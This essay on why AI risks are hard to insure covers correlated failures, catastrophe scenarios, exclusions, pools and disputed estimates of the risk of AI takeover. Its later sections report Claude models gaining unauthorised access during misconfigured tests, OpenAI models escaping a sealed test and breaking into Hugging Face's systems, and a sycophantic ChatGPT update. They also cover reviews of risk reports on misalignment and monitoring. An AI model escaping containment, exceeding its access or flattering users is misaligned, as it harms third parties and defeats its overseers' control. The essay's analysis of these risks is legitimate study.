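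These policies should produce some of the claims data that insurers now lack, but companies will claim for many AI losses under other policies. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for companies that buy insurance, explains that most AI risks lead to familiar kinds of claim. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal a company's payroll, for example, the company claims under its crime policy. To learn how often AI causes losses, insurers will therefore have to record AI's role in ordinary claims too.

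## When one failure affects many users at once

How far insurers' losses in a single year can depart from the average depends on whether one cause can produce losses for many policyholders at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. Better claims data would give insurers a more accurate average loss, but would not show how large that departure could be.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance of a loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 a year, with a standard deviation of about 3. It should see more than 19 losses in fewer than 1 year in 200. Now suppose that all 1,000 policyholders rely on one model, which fails on average once a century, and that they all suffer a loss when it does. Each still has a 1% chance of a loss and the average is still 10 a year, but in any given year there are either no losses or 1,000.

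At $50,000 per loss, the expected loss is $500 per policyholder in both cases. But to be able to pay all claims in at least 199 years out of 200, the insurer needs $450,000 on top of the expected losses in the first case and $49.5 million in the second. If investors want 8% a year on that money, the capital loading on each premium is $36 in the first case and $3,960 in the second.

### Small correlations and large portfolios

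Most groups of policyholders fall between these extremes. Suppose that each of n policyholders has a probability p of a loss, and that the losses of any two have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Then

> standard deviation of the number of losses = √[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)]

| Correlation | Standard deviation with 1,000 policyholders (average 10 losses) | Standard deviation with 100,000 policyholders (average 1,000 losses) |
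|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 995 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 9,950 |

If each policyholder has a 1% chance of a loss, a correlation of 0.01 means that when one has a loss, another's chance rises to about 2%. This small correlation more than triples the standard deviation of total losses for 1,000 policyholders, and for 100,000 it makes the standard deviation about as large as the average. An insurer can make its results more predictable by selling more policies when losses are independent, but this soon stops working if the losses have even a slight common cause.

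Spreading customers across models helps more. If the 1,000 policyholders are split evenly among four models that fail independently, a single failure causes 250 losses instead of 1,000, and the standard deviation halves to about 50. But years with a failure become more common, about 4 in 100 instead of 1 in 100.

### Why a million conversations are not a million tests

Correlation also weakens the evidence behind an estimate. Suppose the insurer has covered the same 1,000 policyholders for ten years without a loss. If it treats this as 10,000 independent policyholder-years, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% a year. But if the policyholders all rely on one model, the insurer has seen only ten independent years, and the correct upper bound is 26% a year. Even a model that fails once a century has a 90% chance of going ten years without failing.

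For conversations that share causes of failure, such as the model version or a new method of attack, the equivalent number of independent conversations is

> n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.001, a million conversations give about as precise an estimate of the long-run failure rate as 1,000 independent ones, and a billion would give one that is hardly more precise.

A large sample of conversations can measure how often the current version fails under current conditions, but not how likely the next update is to introduce a defect for everyone. That estimate depends on the number of updates observed. After 20 comparable updates without a serious defect, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of one in the next update is still 14%. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic would count as one failure in such a series, however many conversations it affected.

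A large denominator can be misleading, as a recent search of test records shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. One partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the real internet.

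Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, or 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, so the rate was four in 481 million, or about 1 in 120 million. Neither rate is much help in predicting future cases, because the next one depends on whether someone makes a similar mistake in setting up a test. Counting the test set-ups, and how many had a faulty connection, would be more useful.

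### How many customers share a model

Trout and colleagues write that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but this figure is uncertain. It may measure spending instead of deployments, because elsewhere they call it a share of the market, and they cite the same source for it as for the growth in companies' AI spending. They also say that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of AI agents rely on these three providers.

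Even an accurate total would not show how many customers a single failure could affect. If the three providers share the 80% equally, a failure at one could affect about 27% of deployments, but if one of them has 60%, its failure could affect 60%. Each provider also offers several models, which may not share a defect. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps during an outage, but it helps much less when a model keeps running and gives subtly wrong answers, because developers don't know to switch.

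Customers of different model providers can share other weaknesses. Three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Some attacks work on models from several developers, and one court ruling can make many companies liable for the same practice. Trout and colleagues note that attacks capable of disrupting agents in general have so far been demonstrations and have not caused a major loss. Rapid patching helps, since a flaw has less time to spread if developers rebuild much of the software every few months.

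### A shared failure against the tests of insurability

Insurers have standard criteria for deciding whether a private market can cover a risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, apply six of them to several AI risks, including hallucination (when a model invents false information) and the failure of a model that many companies use.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Failure of a shared model |
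|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can assess their probability and size | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The maximum loss is bounded | Met | Not met |
| Customers can afford the premium | Met | Not met |
| Losses are not deliberate or encouraged by the cover | Met | Met |

Some of these judgements look generous. The paper acknowledges that none of the AI insurance products it examined has a published claims history, so it is hard to see how insurers can already assess the probability of hallucination losses well. Hallucinations may not be independent either, because an update could make a model give thousands of customers the same false information.

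The conclusion about shared failures is sound, but "not bounded" needs qualifying. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $1 million each can't owe more than $1 billion. The total damage, including damage to people without insurance, has no clear bound. Insurance is hard to afford because the failures aren't independent, as the $3,960 capital charge in the earlier example shows.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar exercise by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body. The association assessed generative AI against nine criteria and found that it failed three outright, including those on the maximum possible loss and on insurers' lack of information about their customers. The lack of information makes the problem of the maximum loss worse, because an insurer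 that doesn't know which models its customers use can't tell whether its 1,000 policies will produce about 10 losses a year or occasionally 1,000 at once.

### Scenarios in place of claims

Insurers faced the same difficulty with hurricanes and earthquakes, for which a few decades of claims are a poor guide to the worst year. A catastrophe model replaces the claims history with a list of possible events, including some that have never happened. Each event has an estimated frequency. The modeller works out which policyholders it would affect, how much each would lose and how much their policies would pay. Then

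> average annual loss = sum over events of (frequency × loss)

The figures in this example are invented.

| Event | Frequency | Insured loss | Contribution to the annual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day outage at a model provider | 1 in 10 years | $20 million | $2 million |
| Faulty update that gives wrong answers for a week | 1 in 50 years | $200 million | $4 million |
| Malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent | 1 in 250 years | $1.5 billion | $6 million |

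The average annual loss is $12 million, and the chance of losing at least $200 million in a single event is about 2.4% a year. Half of the average comes from the event we know least about. The average would triple to $36 million if that event happened once in 50 years, and fall to $7.5 million if it happened once in 1,000 years. The technology is too new for anyone to determine from claims records which frequency is right.

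Hurricane modellers can draw on long weather records and the physics of storms. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure has no comparable outside trigger and no obvious scale of intensity. Providers report outages and publish post-mortems, which give a rough frequency for the first event in the table, and cyber insurers' models of cloud outages can give another. For the other two events, modellers must rely mostly on event trees and expert judgement, which have the same weaknesses here as for any new technology.

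Trout and colleagues urge risk-modelling firms to begin building AI catastrophe scenarios, with estimates of the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years, but don't provide such estimates themselves. They think it is too early to speculate about how often failures will emerge from interactions among many agents, or how severe those failures will be.

Insurers have started without much data before. Zhu notes that cyber insurers used scenarios and accumulation models before they had long claims histories. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, partly because the insurers' own engineers inspected the plants. But the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, as CSIS points out in a related argument, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes.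 Insurers could plausibly inspect the few leading model developers, which would help them estimate how often a shared defect occurs. To estimate its cost, they would still need to know how all the developers' customers use the model.

A scenario can be useful even when its frequency is a guess. An insurer that could not survive a $1.5 billion loss can sell fewer policies to users of the same model, whether it expects the event once in 50 years or once in 1,000.

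### How exclusions and limits distort the record

For now, insurers mostly limit their risk of many claims from one failure by covering less. Trout and colleagues report that AI policies exclude large outages at model providers and have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. According to CSIS, more than 60 US insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests by April. One filing, by W.R. Berkley, excludes claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

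These terms also limit what anyone can learn from claims. Excluded losses never become paid claims, and a $40 million loss under a policy with a $10 million limit may appear in payment records as $10 million. An analyst who calculates severity from payments has to correct for the limits, but no correction can recover losses that customers didn't report because they knew the policy didn't cover them.

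The range of insurance products on sale is also a poor guide to how often failures occur. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that compared insurance products with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, which caused none of the recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Drift may still cause harm that goes unrecorded, because a slow decline seldom makes the news.

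The wording of a contract can determine how many events are counted. Suppose that one faulty update causes 1,000 losses of $50,000 each, and that the insurer has reinsurance for the part of any event's losses above $5 million. If the contract treats the update as one event, the reinsurer pays $45 million. If it treats each loss as a separate event, the reinsurer pays nothing. Both companies could agree on how often faulty updates happen and how much damage they do, and still have very different expected losses.

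CSIS quotes two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Their forecast is reasonable for ordinary losses but less convincing for a failure that hits thousands of customers at once, because years of ordinary claims would give insurers little evidence of how often such failures occur.

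### Pools and public cover

Some proposals reduce the need to know in advance how often failures will occur. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear operator carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a second layer. Because they contribute after the accident, nobody has to set the right annual premium for that layer beforehand. As CSIS describes it, Trout and colleagues' version for AI would have about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS wants federal money to cover losses beyond that. The pool's members would still have to agree on their shares, which requires only an estimate of their relative risks. They would also have to ensure that they could pay after a disaster that damaged the whole industry.

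A catastrophe bond requires more information because its investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified event occurs. They need to know how often that event is likely to occur to judge the price, and they need a trigger that everyone can observe. Leung and colleagues explain that there is no accepted trigger for AI failures. An outage may be easy to measure but cause few insured losses, and many losses may occur without one if a model gives wrong answers that go unnoticed.

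A government can cover losses too large for private capital, but it then has to estimate how often they will occur. CSIS proposes preparing a federal backstop and first collecting the incident data needed to set its terms. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues warn that the US backstop for terrorism is in practice a subsidy. If a government underestimates the frequency of losses and so charges too little, taxpayers make up the difference and companies have less reason to prevent the losses.

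### Catastrophes with no record

For some possible disasters, there are no claims, and the scenarios are in dispute. In one scenario, a misaligned AI system, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, causes a catastrophe. Developers have begun to publish assessments of this risk, usually in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's models of summer 2025. Anthropic rated the risk "low" for its models of July 2026.

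Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the later rating, breaks the argument into graded claims. It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely". In each of four supporting claims, about earlier models, training experiments, the training process and test results, it rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined strength of these claims again depends on how correlated they are. If two independent pieces of evidence each cut the odds tenfold, together they cut them a hundredfold. But if both rely on the assumption that a model can't hide its aims from testers, and that assumption is wrong, both may be worthless.

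METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

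How long a low risk rating will last depends on why it is low. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has somewhere between a 1% and a 20% chance of having dangerous aims, and that a model with such aims would have a 0.1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is between 0.001% and 0.02%, which is low across the whole range. If a more capable model with such aims would have a 50% chance of being able to cause one, the combined risk is between 0.5% and 10%, and the uncertainty about the model's aims now matters a great deal. A year without a catastrophe under the weaker model would provide almost no evidence about the stronger one.

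METR's reviews of a different risk show the same difficulty. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

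### The dispute over numbers

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes people will do better than that, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

The argument for such numbers is that people can disagree about a risk without noticing if they describe it only in words. Two people can both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million, and they would support very different precautions. Anyone who gives a number also has to state the event, the period and the conditions, and others can ask which step of the argument produced it.

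The case against giving a number is that it looks like a measurement but is not based on an observed frequency, and, as Jackson and colleagues noted, there are no outcomes to test it against. Waiting for outcomes would not help much. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 60% if the true risk were 5% a year and 99% if it were 0.1%, so ten such years would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. People also drop the conditions when they repeat a number, so "50% if developers take no extra care" easily becomes "50%". Mengesha and colleagues' rule of giving no estimate when the range exceeds a factor of 100 would exclude many of these numbers.

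People disagree about what warning signs imply, so the signs don't resolve the dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of the developer site Hugging Face. Christiano argues that the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, though the models did not see humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. CSIS notes that this and similar incidents over the summer caused no substantial harm. Nobody knows how many such episodes to expect for each catastrophe, or whether models are likely to take the missing steps.

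Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on its use. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would cut the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 1,000. People who put the chance at 1% and 10% can therefore agree to pay, while someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 will refuse, and the two sides can concentrate on why their estimates differ. An insurer asked to cover the same disaster needs a more precise estimate, because the expected loss at 10% is ten times the expected loss at 1%.
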